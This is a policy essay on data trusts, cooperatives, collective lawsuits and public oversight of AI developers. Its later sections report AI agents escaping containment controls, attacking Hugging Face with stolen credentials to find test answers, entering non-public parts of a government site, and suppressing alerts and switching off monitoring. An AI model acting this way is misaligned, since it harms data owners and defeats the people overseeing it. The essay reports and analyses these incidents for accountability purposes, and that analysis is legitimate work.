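Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a much larger scheme in Toronto. In 2017 it won the chance to plan a high-tech district on the city's waterfront and committed US$50 million to the planning. Sensors there would have collected data on how people used the streets and buildings. In 2018, after complaints about surveillance, the company proposed that an independent "civic data trust" should control this data. Ann Cavoukian, a prominent privacy adviser to the project, resigned because the trust wouldn't have forced other companies to remove identifying details when they collected the data.

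The trust Sidewalk Labs proposed wasn't a trust in the legal sense, and the people walking past the sensors would not have been its settlors. Their only practical way to withhold their data would have been to stay away. Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the land, insisted on existing privacy law and public control instead, and Sidewalk Labs dropped the trust in late 2019. It abandoned the whole project in May 2020, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. The case is little evidence of whether residents would join a trust of their own, but it is a good example of a company offering one to make its data collection more acceptable.

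Delacroix and Lawrence helped lead the Data Trusts Initiative, which set out to test their version of a data trust. The Data Trusts Initiative (2021) described a trust as a way for individuals to pool their existing legal rights. The initiative used philanthropic money to fund three pilots, including one with families in a Scottish study of newborn children and another with residents of Brixham, a fishing town in Devon.

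The third pilot concerned English medical records. In 2021 the government postponed a plan to collect 55 million people's family doctor records, after critics complained that patients had too little say. The pilot asked patients who had opted out of sharing their records whether they would trust a body that acted for them. They were a sensible group to ask, because a trust could add their data to what is already shared. But the three projects mainly produced consultations and designs, and none seems to have become a working trust that holds its members' rights.

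*Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), by Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute, found a similar gap between interest and practice in a survey of 45 people who ran data trusts and projects like them or worked on related topics. Most were optimistic about data trusts. Their projects performed many of the functions of a trust, but combining all the elements of one, including independent trustees with fiduciary duties, remained difficult.

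### Cooperatives

Members of a cooperative own it and normally have one vote each. MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative founded in 2015, offers people accounts for storing health data. Account holders decide study by study whether researchers can use their data. In one project with a Bern hospital, thousands of people with hay fever used an app to record their symptoms. MIDATA doesn't pay people for data, and it spends any surplus on its platform and on research.

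MIDATA has lasted much longer than the trust pilots, probably because hospitals and universities will pay for its services. It gives people control over their own records and a vote on how the cooperative is run. But because each person decides separately whether to share their data, MIDATA can't credibly threaten to withhold everyone's data from a company that offers bad terms.

Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, collected data from people who drove for companies such as Uber and Lyft. Its app showed members which hours and areas paid best, and it planned to sell combined data to city transport agencies and share the profits with drivers. The app gave each driver a direct benefit, which is Olson's answer to free riding. The cooperative still seems to have closed. A few city agencies are a small market, and the drivers could not make Uber or Lyft buy anything.

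A less commercial project in Colorado achieved more. Researchers and a drivers' union built FairFare, a tool that estimates how much of each fare the company keeps. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed data on more than 76,000 trips. The union's organisers said the results helped them pass a 2024 state law that requires ride companies to disclose more about fares and pay. They had an interest in saying so, but the project is still a rare case in which pooled data seems to have contributed to a binding rule. A group of 45 was enough because the project aimed to produce evidence, not to withhold data from a company.

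### Worker Info Exchange

The clearest victories came from drivers who used rights they already had. James Farrar, a former Uber driver, founded Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit that makes data access requests for gig workers. By the end of 2021 it had sent more than 500 requests to companies including Uber, Ola and Deliveroo. The companies often returned incomplete data or none.

Groups of drivers, supported by Farrar's organisation and a drivers' union, sued Uber and Ola in Amsterdam, where both companies had European offices. Uber argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted to pool their data and use it to bargain. In March 2021 the district court rejected this argument but ordered only limited disclosure.

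In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further and ordered the companies to explain how their systems used drivers' data in decisions such as assigning trips and setting fares. It found that Uber had dismissed several drivers through an automated process in which human reviewers had little more than a symbolic role. It also rejected the companies' claim that trade secrets justified withholding the information. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers the explanation it owed them.

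These rulings mainly gave drivers information, rather than money or a say in the system. The data became much more useful once drivers combined it, because one driver can't tell from her own records whether the company has increased its share of fares generally. Researchers at the University of Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, and found that Uber's median share rose from 25% to 29% after it introduced a new pricing system in 2023. On a £20 fare, that is 80p less for the driver. Uber disputes the findings. In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange threatened a collective claim against Uber under the Dutch law that lets foundations seek damages for a whole group.

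More than 170 French drivers used a mandate to similar effect, complaining through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber twice in 2024, with the money going to the state rather than the drivers. It imposed €10 million in January, partly for making access requests unnecessarily difficult, and €290 million in August for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection.

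Chatbot users could partly copy this method. A few thousand people could request their own conversations and pool them to study, for example, whether the model gives women different career advice from men. The right of access wouldn't let them see all of the model's training data, and companies can refuse excessive requests. Still, a group with this evidence would be better placed to complain to a regulator or a court.

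### Trials with AI training data

The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 British choirs and used the recordings to train AI models for a 2024 exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London. The gallery and its partners, who included lawyers and King's College London, created a legal framework for managing the recordings as an AI training dataset, according to *Sectoral Data Bargaining* by RadicalxChange, the foundation Prewitt heads. RadicalxChange calls the body that looks after the data a "trusted data intermediary."

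The choirs made the recordings for the project, so no developer had already copied them, which gave the choirs an advantage over most creators. But a developer could hire other choirs, so the dataset's value probably lies in its quality and clear permissions. RadicalxChange's description of the project mentions no commercial licence and no payment to the singers. The project therefore shows that amateur musicians and lawyers can agree on rules for a dataset, at least with a gallery's support, but not that a developer would accept them.

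RadicalxChange and OpenMined, a foundation that develops privacy software, are also building an intermediary for news organisations. Publishers, or a body representing a whole sector, would use its software to decide which developers can train or fine-tune models on their articles. RadicalxChange's *EU Data Union Strategy*, a submission to the EU, argues that such software would let owners control how much of their data a buyer uses and charge for each use. A publisher could then earn money every time a model drew on its archive, instead of selling a copy once and losing control of it.

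The per-use model only works if the developer doesn't already have the articles, so it would suit unpublished archives and new reporting better than old articles, which have spread across the web. Fan and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a developer loses little by training without news sites. So far the project is a proposal with some software, and RadicalxChange has named no publishers as members and reported no revenue.

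### The Data Governance Act

The EU has tried to create a market for data intermediaries by regulating them through the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. An intermediary has to notify a national authority, run the service through a separate legal entity and stay neutral. It can charge fees, but it can't sell the data it handles or use it to develop its own products. The Act explicitly covers data cooperatives, which can help members use their rights and negotiate terms on their behalf.

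Neutrality is hard to reconcile with the role of a trustee, who is supposed to take the beneficiaries' side. The Act reduces this conflict by requiring intermediaries to act in individuals' best interests when helping them use their rights. But most of the businesses it covers resemble marketplaces more than unions. One of the two Spanish intermediaries described by the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), collects people's tax, employment and debt documents so that financial companies can use them.

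The EU expected 100 to 150 intermediaries. Only 27 had registered by November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The Commission's public register listed 33 by May 2026, with twelve in France, ten in the Netherlands and none in Germany, Italy or Poland. Numbers were low partly because governments were slow. In May 2024 the Commission began proceedings against 18 member states that had not designated an authority to run the scheme, and six still had not done so 18 months later.

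A second register lists "data altruism" organisations, non-profits that collect donated data for purposes such as medical research. One of the first was DATALOG, a Barcelona association through which residents can donate data about their city.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Registration would become voluntary, and intermediaries would no longer need a separate legal entity. The Commission would also drop its planned rulebook for data altruism. It estimates that a separate entity costs about €40,000 a year, out of total fixed costs of about €250,000. It expects that removing the requirement would attract 21 to 36 more intermediaries.

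That estimate starts from 150 existing intermediaries, but only 27 had registered in Europe. If the same percentages apply to those 27, the change would attract four to six more. The estimate also assumes that intermediaries respond to lower costs as other digital businesses do, which may not be true if they have no customers.

The European digital rights group EDRi objects on different grounds, warning in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that a trust label will mean little without enforceable obligations behind it. The Commission concedes that its changes could reduce transparency and users' trust, but thinks the effect will be limited because the market is so small. That reply is reasonable for now, but it would be much less reassuring if the changes succeeded and the market grew.

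None of these changes was law by late October 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and talks with the European Parliament were due to follow. An earlier Council draft would have required intermediaries to give data buyers fair and non-discriminatory access (Simmons & Simmons, *Regulating Data*, 2026). Such a duty might limit a cooperative's power to refuse a developer it distrusted, much as German law limits GEMA's. Parliament's draft, published in June, added new rules on intermediaries, according to MLex, but its political groups were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

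The Omnibus could affect workers' groups more than intermediaries. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber made a similar argument in Amsterdam and lost. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded the Omnibus would weaken workers' data rights. The institute speaks for unions, but its concern seems justified, because a company might well be able to challenge a driver's request if she wants to check her pay or contest her dismissal.

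### Why so few people have joined

Lack of money may partly explain the weak uptake. Intermediaries have told the Commission almost consistently that they can't find a sound business model if they aren't allowed to sell extra services, such as data analysis. If the Commission's figure of €250,000 a year is right, a trust with 10,000 members must raise €25 a year per member, either from the members or from the companies that use their data, before it can pay anyone. With a million members, it would need only 25 cents each. Few of the projects have reached 10,000 people, and most relied on grants that lasted a few years at most.

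Members also have little to gain. The models by Acemoglu, Bergemann and their colleagues imply that one person's data is worth almost nothing to a buyer who has similar data from other people. For most people, a few cents a year won't justify reading a trust's terms. The drivers, by contrast, had their pay and jobs at stake.

The third explanation is that companies don't have to deal with a trust. A developer can ignore a letter from trustees, whereas a company must normally answer an access request within a month. The Data Governance Act gave intermediaries rules to obey but no power over companies. This lack of power probably explains more than the lack of money does. Worker Info Exchange was small and had modest funds, but the courts could fine a company that didn't answer. The comparison is imperfect, because the drivers had a strong personal motive as well as an enforceable right.

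Supporters of data trusts can therefore reply that nobody has really tried one. No pilot has given trustees exclusive control of their members' rights, and no law has required developers to negotiate with them. India offers some support for the view that legal backing matters. Its central bank licenses "account aggregators", which pass people's financial records between banks and lenders if those people consent. A lender that wants data through the system generally has to share its own. The network started in 2021 and had handled more than 100 million consents by 2024. But the aggregators don't bargain over the data, and people used them because they wanted a loan. India's experience therefore shows that a legal framework can lead to wide use, but doesn't show that it can give people bargaining power.

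The reply is also limited, because many institutions would look promising if a law forced everyone to deal with them, and a government willing to pass such a law might regulate the developers directly.

### What a pilot can show

Pilots are a good way to test recruitment and cost. If a trust invites 1,000 randomly chosen patients and 50 join, the share of all such patients who would join is probably between about 4% and 6%, which is precise enough to plan a larger scheme. Most pilots have instead recruited people who were already interested, so their results are a poor guide to how other people would respond. Pilot reports also rarely include the number of people who ignored the invitation or left, or the cost per member.

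Pilots can also test whether members understand and accept decisions trustees make for them. A few hundred members are enough if the trustees face a real choice, such as whether to accept a developer's offer that some members dislike.

A small pilot can't test bargaining power, because a developer that loses access to 500 people's data loses almost nothing. A useful test would need a nearly complete pool of data, such as the hospital records of a whole region, trustees with the legal power to refuse access, and a developer that wanted the data but had a reason to resist the terms. A government could run such a test with a public health service for a few years and compare the terms the trustees got with those that neighbouring regions got by negotiating alone.

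## Oversight roles these bodies could hold over AI models

An oversight role is a continuing power to check or limit what an AI developer does. A patients' trust would hold one if it could refuse a developer access to hospital records. Most of what collective bodies have won from technology companies is a one-time payment or order. At least six oversight roles look plausible, and most already exist somewhere in a weak form.

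### Inspecting training data

A collecting society that suspects a developer of using its members' works needs a legal right to inspect the data, and it now usually has to sue to get one. GEMA's disclosure orders came from a court, and American claimants can search a developer's files only during discovery. These searches are slow. In November 2024 lawyers for the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* told a judge that they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers the company had set up for them. They said its engineers had then accidentally erased the results on one of the machines.

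The training-data summaries that EU law requires give everyone a little information without a lawsuit. The official template asks developers to list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. A novelist could check whether the list included a pirate library, but not whether the developer had copied her book from it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had the power to fine their developers since 2 August 2026, going by the dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

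The House of Lords committee that questioned Newton-Rex wants much more detail. In a March 2026 report, it suggested that developers make confidential disclosures to a regulator, which would tell rightsholders whether a developer had trained on their works (summarised in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright*, 2026). A collecting society could ask about its whole repertoire at once, but some answers would be wrong. If the matching software made one false match in every 1,000 lyrics, a society that asked about 500,000 lyrics the developer had never used would get about 500 false matches.

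The bigger weakness is that proving a work was used doesn't prove infringement. If training on a lawfully bought book is fair use, a regulator's confirmation that the book was used gives its author no infringement claim over the training. The European Parliament's proposed presumption of infringement wouldn't help authors against a developer that disclosed its data.

### Attaching conditions to licences

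A licence can limit what a developer does with the data and require it to report back. This requires no new law if rightsholders can refuse and the developer wants the material enough to accept the terms. Collecting societies already require broadcasters to report what they play, and often reserve the right to inspect the broadcasters' accounts. STIM's AI licence, which makes attribution software compulsory, is the nearest precedent for AI.

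An accountant can confirm that a developer paid 30% of its revenue, but it is much harder to confirm that the developer never used a set of medical records to build an insurance product. A data trust would probably need access to the developer's training logs. It would probably also need a right to terminate the licence, and that right would have to remain effective after the model had learned from the data. The licence could, for example, require the developer to retire the model if it broke the terms, though a developer would accept that only for data it badly wanted.

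Two of the four kinds of body are also limited in the conditions they can attach to a licence. In Germany a developer could challenge an unusual restriction as unreasonable, because collecting societies there must by law license on reasonable terms. An open source foundation can't restrict uses without giving up the open source label. The accepted definition forbids discrimination against "fields of endeavor", so a licence that banned military use, for instance, wouldn't qualify.

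### Monitoring a settlement

When a court orders a company to change its behavior, somebody has to check that it complies. American judges can already appoint monitors, and SafeRent's settlement gave a civil rights group the job of validating any new score for voucher holders.

The best precedent for technical monitoring comes from the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft. The 2002 judgment set up a committee of three software experts, who worked on site, read Microsoft's source code and interviewed its staff at the company's expense. Parts of the judgment lasted until 2011. So a court can put expert inspectors inside a powerful software company for years. However, the committee had to keep what it learned confidential, and the government couldn't use the committee's findings as evidence in court.

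Class lawyers are a poor substitute for such a committee, since they earn nothing from a case once it ends. Judges could easily change that by extending Judge Martínez-Olguín's approach in *Bartz* and holding back part of the lawyers' fee until an independent expert confirms that the defendant changed its product. This would work for a few years at most, and a frontier developer might have replaced the model by then.

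### Running an opt-out register

A register would list works whose owners don't want developers to train on them. Developers would have to consult it only if a law required them to. No such law exists yet, although the European Parliament wants the EU's intellectual property office to manage opt-outs. Spawning, a start-up that Herndon and Dryhurst co-founded, has run a voluntary version. Owners registered more than a billion works, and Stability AI promised to respect the list for one of its image generators, but other developers were free to ignore it.

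The closest comparison to a register with legal force is the US National Do Not Call Registry, which lists about 250 million phone numbers that telemarketers may not call. Legitimate companies mostly obey it, while fraudsters, who are already breaking the law, keep calling. AI developers would probably respond to a register of works in a similar way. The register would not affect models that have already learned from the listed works.

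Collecting societies already have lists of works, but they would have a conflict of interest as registrars of opt-outs, because they earn a fee when a developer licenses a song and nothing when the developer does not use it. The Kluwer Copyright Blog makes a related criticism of the EU's rule, which lets owners choose only between excluding their works and allowing unpaid use. A society could offer a paid licence alongside the register, but it should let each songwriter choose between them. The Lords committee would rather drop the opt-out model and start from licensing.

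### Suing under the EU AI Act

Consumer groups can already sue over breaches of the AI Act. Article 110 adds the Act to the laws covered by the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions, and it has applied since 27 July 2026 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Only a "qualified entity" can bring such an action. This is a body that an EU country has approved to represent consumers on a not-for-profit basis, according to Matheson's *The Representative Actions Directive and the rise of artificial intelligence*. There were 88 qualified entities in October 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining qualified entity* (2026).

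A qualified entity can ask for an injunction without proving that anyone lost money or getting consumers' permission. To win compensation, it generally needs consumers to opt in, though countries can let it represent those who don't opt out. What it can sue over depends on which parts of the Act apply.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
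| Rules for general-purpose models, including training-data summaries | 2 August 2025 (August 2027 for models already on sale) |
| Telling people when they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on sale) |
| Ban on tools for sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
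| Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The new ban looks like the most promising starting point. It responds to the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people used to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children, according to *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* by BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations. The harm is obvious, the victims include ordinary consumers, and a group can test whether a tool still produces such images.

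No group seems to have used Article 110 yet. BEUC's September 2026 newsletter, *From Collective Harm to Redress*, describes actions against Snapchat, Netflix and Amazon, but none under the AI Act. The nearest precedents rely on other laws. A Cologne court upheld a consumer organisation's lawsuit over Snapchat's chatbot, finding that the company had unlawfully used minors' data for advertising (vzbv, *Urteil*). A consumer centre in Lower Saxony has also sent warning letters to the European offices of OpenAI and Anthropic about their subscriptions (Gerke, *KI-Abonnements auf dem juristischen Prüfstand*).

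Delay is one likely cause of failure. Dutch courts have taken 554 days on average to decide whether a collective action can go ahead, according to BEUC. At that pace, a foundation that filed on the day Article 110 took effect could expect a decision around February 2028, by which time the developer would probably have retired the model. Latvian judges, by contrast, have ten days to accept a claim. Spain hasn't put the directive into national law, more than three years after the deadline.

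Dutch groups also face a stricter test of whether people support them. In July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that The Privacy Collective can't rely on anonymous clicks of support in its case against Oracle and Salesforce unless it connects them to actual people. This safeguard is sensible but burdensome for a group that claims to represent ten million internet users.

The directive also protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, so it doesn't help a songwriter whose songs a developer has copied, and it may not help a job applicant whom an AI system rejects. Nikiforov (2025), in *Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap*, proposes letting groups of non-consumers sue, making opt-out the preferred model and lowering the threshold for showing support. These changes would widen access considerably, but they would also make it easier to bring weak cases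 in the hope of a settlement.

### Guarding sensitive datasets

A body that controls scarce data can decide who trains on it and for what purpose. UK Biobank, a British charity, does this with the health records and genetic data of 500,000 volunteers, and researchers must apply for access. The EU is building a public version, the European Health Data Space, whose rules on research and AI training mostly apply from 2029. National bodies will issue permits to use health records inside secure computer systems. The law forbids some uses, such as refusing people insurance or raising their premiums.

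Official gatekeepers can lose people's trust. In 2023 the *Observer* reported that UK Biobank had let insurance companies use its data despite an earlier assurance that it would not. The charity replied that the assurance covered only data that could identify volunteers. Both accounts may be accurate, but a volunteer would understandably feel misled. A data trust with a fiduciary duty would have given volunteers a clearer route to court.

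Even a careful gatekeeper has to decide whether a trained model can leave the secure system, because its weights may contain memorised records. A body can also act as gatekeeper only for data that isn't already public. For example, the Arc Institute, a research organisation, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, to make it harder to misuse. But many of those genomes are freely available, so someone else can add them back.

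### The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents

The six roles mostly concern what goes into a model or how a company uses it on people. In mid-2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools with little supervision) caused a different kind of harm.

In June an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs reached non-public parts of a government website that publishes Medicare statistics. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had seen only aggregate figures and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to a government server, but investigators had not confirmed this. Neither side had evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

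That leaves Australian patients with nothing to sue for. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy without proving loss, and seven people with similar claims are enough for a federal class action, but the invasion must involve private information. The government is the obvious claimant because it had to investigate its own systems. No class action over the incident seems to have followed.

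If the model had opened a million patient records, lawyers would probably have competed to represent the patients. Australians brought class actions after hackers stole customer records from the phone company Optus and the insurer Medibank in 2022, although they sued the companies that had lost the data. Victims also have to know about a breach before they can sue, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government. The government was slow too, according to emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

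The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was more serious. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI's experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

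Hugging Face itself has the best claim, for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. The main US computer crime law lets a victim sue if it lost at least $5,000 in a year, but the victim must show that the access was intentional. OpenAI could reply that it never told its agents to attack anyone, and nobody knows how a court would treat an agent's own decision. A negligence claim wouldn't require proof of intent, but courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses caused by negligence.

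Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets. Five customers are too few for a class action, since American courts usually expect about 40 members, and they may not have lost any money. From December 2026, new EU rules will make it easier to sue over defective software, and Bird & Bird's *Consumer claims in the EU* predicts that this will lead to more class actions. But the rules cover injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, so they wouldn't help a customer whose files an agent only read.

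None of the four kinds of body was well placed to respond. A collecting society's mandates cover copyright, and a data trust can act only for data its members have put into it. An open source foundation could at most use a protocol it hosts to require agents to keep better records, if its member companies agreed.

### Two lawsuits in San Francisco

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face and Australian incidents, a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing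 or deploying new AI models.

California's Unfair Competition Law covers almost any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, but a private claimant must have lost money or property because of it. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice. This gives the four groups a way to sue that no individual Australian patient or ChatGPT user has. Private claimants can't win damages under the law, and the groups are asking only for an injunction.

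The groups' request is far broader than anything courts ordered in the SafeRent or Clearview cases. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the development of superintelligence among the practices the groups call unlawful. A judge would have to define a "more capable" model and then supervise five of the world's richest developers. California courts can decline cases under this law that would require them to make complex economic policy, and the companies will surely ask the court to decline this one. A narrower demand, such as independent checks on the systems that isolate agents during tests, would have a better chance. The groups may have made a broad request deliberately, since a lawsuit can also put pressure on lawmakers.

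Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court. He calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). He also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, as well as public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a whole community shares. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. The first point is a reasonable complaint about fairness but a weak defence, because other companies' failures don't excuse OpenAI's.

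The state doesn't need to show that it lost any money, and it can seek civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of the more than 80 incidents in the complaint counted as one violation by each of OpenAI's two legal entities, the penalty would be about $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation by each entity for every Californian whom OpenAI had misled about safety, and there were a million of them, the penalty would be $5 billion. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

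Bonta could also demand documents before filing a lawsuit, which no private group can do. The state subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. According to the complaint, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. It had made only 27 of these cases public. A non-profit would normally have to sue and survive a motion to dismiss before it got far with such questions.

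### Public oversight of frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers report on their safety work whether or not anyone has sued them.

| Law | Main dates | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
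| Illinois's SB 315 | From 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit rule from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws address risks that private bodies struggle to turn into legal claims. A regulator can ask a developer how it would stop a dangerous model from escaping, even if nobody has lost money yet.

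These laws also have gaps. SB 53 limits its reporting duty to "critical" incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't qualify. Reports go to a state agency, and the public will see only anonymised summaries. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, only the state can seek penalties, so a group of users who think a developer has broken its published framework can complain to the attorney general but can't enforce the law themselves.

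The two systems can still help each other. Subscribers who paid for a product because of a false promise in a published framework may have a consumer claim. An Illinois audit could give a class action technical evidence its lawyers couldn't afford. In Europe, consumer groups could use the AI Office's published decisions to support claims for compensation. This would matter to victims because the Office's fines go into the EU budget.

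The AI Office also has much stronger powers than a consumer group. It can inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company refuses to cooperate. For a company with annual revenue of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to prepare documents that can withstand both collective claims and regulators' inquiries.

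### Should private bodies do this work?

The main argument for private bodies is that a government can lose interest, as the FTC did in the Rytr case. A government may also be a developer's customer, or see the company as a national champion. Public Citizen and GEMA don't face those particular conflicts.

Having many possible claimants also makes it more likely that somebody notices a problem. Suppose five groups each have a 20% chance of discovering that a developer has broken a promise. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The real figure would be lower because the groups would read the same leaks and published reports, but it would still be higher than for a single agency with the same 20% chance.

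Expertise is harder to secure, because judging whether a test environment can contain 700 agents takes security engineers whom AI companies pay extremely well. Software Freedom Conservancy's winter fundraising target might pay for one or two of them. Collective bodies could share a technical staff, as Britain's licensing societies share the CLA, but somebody would have to fund it without having a claim on the results.

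Confidentiality also limits these bodies. A developer can't publish every detail of its security because attackers could use it, so a body that inspected its systems would probably have to keep much of what it learned secret. Its job would be difficult if it learned something alarming and couldn't tell its members, though regulators often face similar limits.

Money can distort private enforcement. A class lawyer may reasonably prefer a large payment now to strict monitoring that earns nothing, and clients who receive $3,000 each might agree. A collecting society that gets a fifth of its income from one developer would have reason to hesitate before challenging that developer's safety record. Regulators have a similar conflict when their staff hope to work in the industry. Funding inspections through a levy on developers, and barring the enforcement body from keeping settlement money, would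 reduce the conflicts for class lawyers and collecting societies.

### When a developer keeps its strongest model to itself

The Hugging Face attack involved experimental models in a test, and OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A developer can therefore cause harm with a model that nobody else can buy, and most private methods don't work on such a model. Users can't boycott a product they have never had, a consumer group has no customers to represent, and the EU's training-data summaries are due only when a model goes on the market.

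In theory, copyright claims survive even if a developer keeps its model private, because it copies books when it trains the model. They would be harder to prove, because GEMA won by prompting public products for lyrics and tunes, which it couldn't do with a system on a private network. Its lawyers would need a whistleblower or a disclosure order.

A collecting society or data trust with scarce data could negotiate a contract that defines "use" to include internal use and requires the developer to report every model it trains on the data, released or not. The developer might refuse, or might agree and then break the contract, which the body would have little chance of discovering. Even so, such a contract is one of the few private tools that could cover an internal model before it harms anyone.

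The four non-profits are trying a more direct route. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they want the court to bar developers from building or releasing more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting research into them. If they won, a developer could no longer avoid the order by keeping a model inside the company. The groups would then have to detect violations without access to the developers' computers.

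California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. A private body could pay for lawyers to advise those employees.
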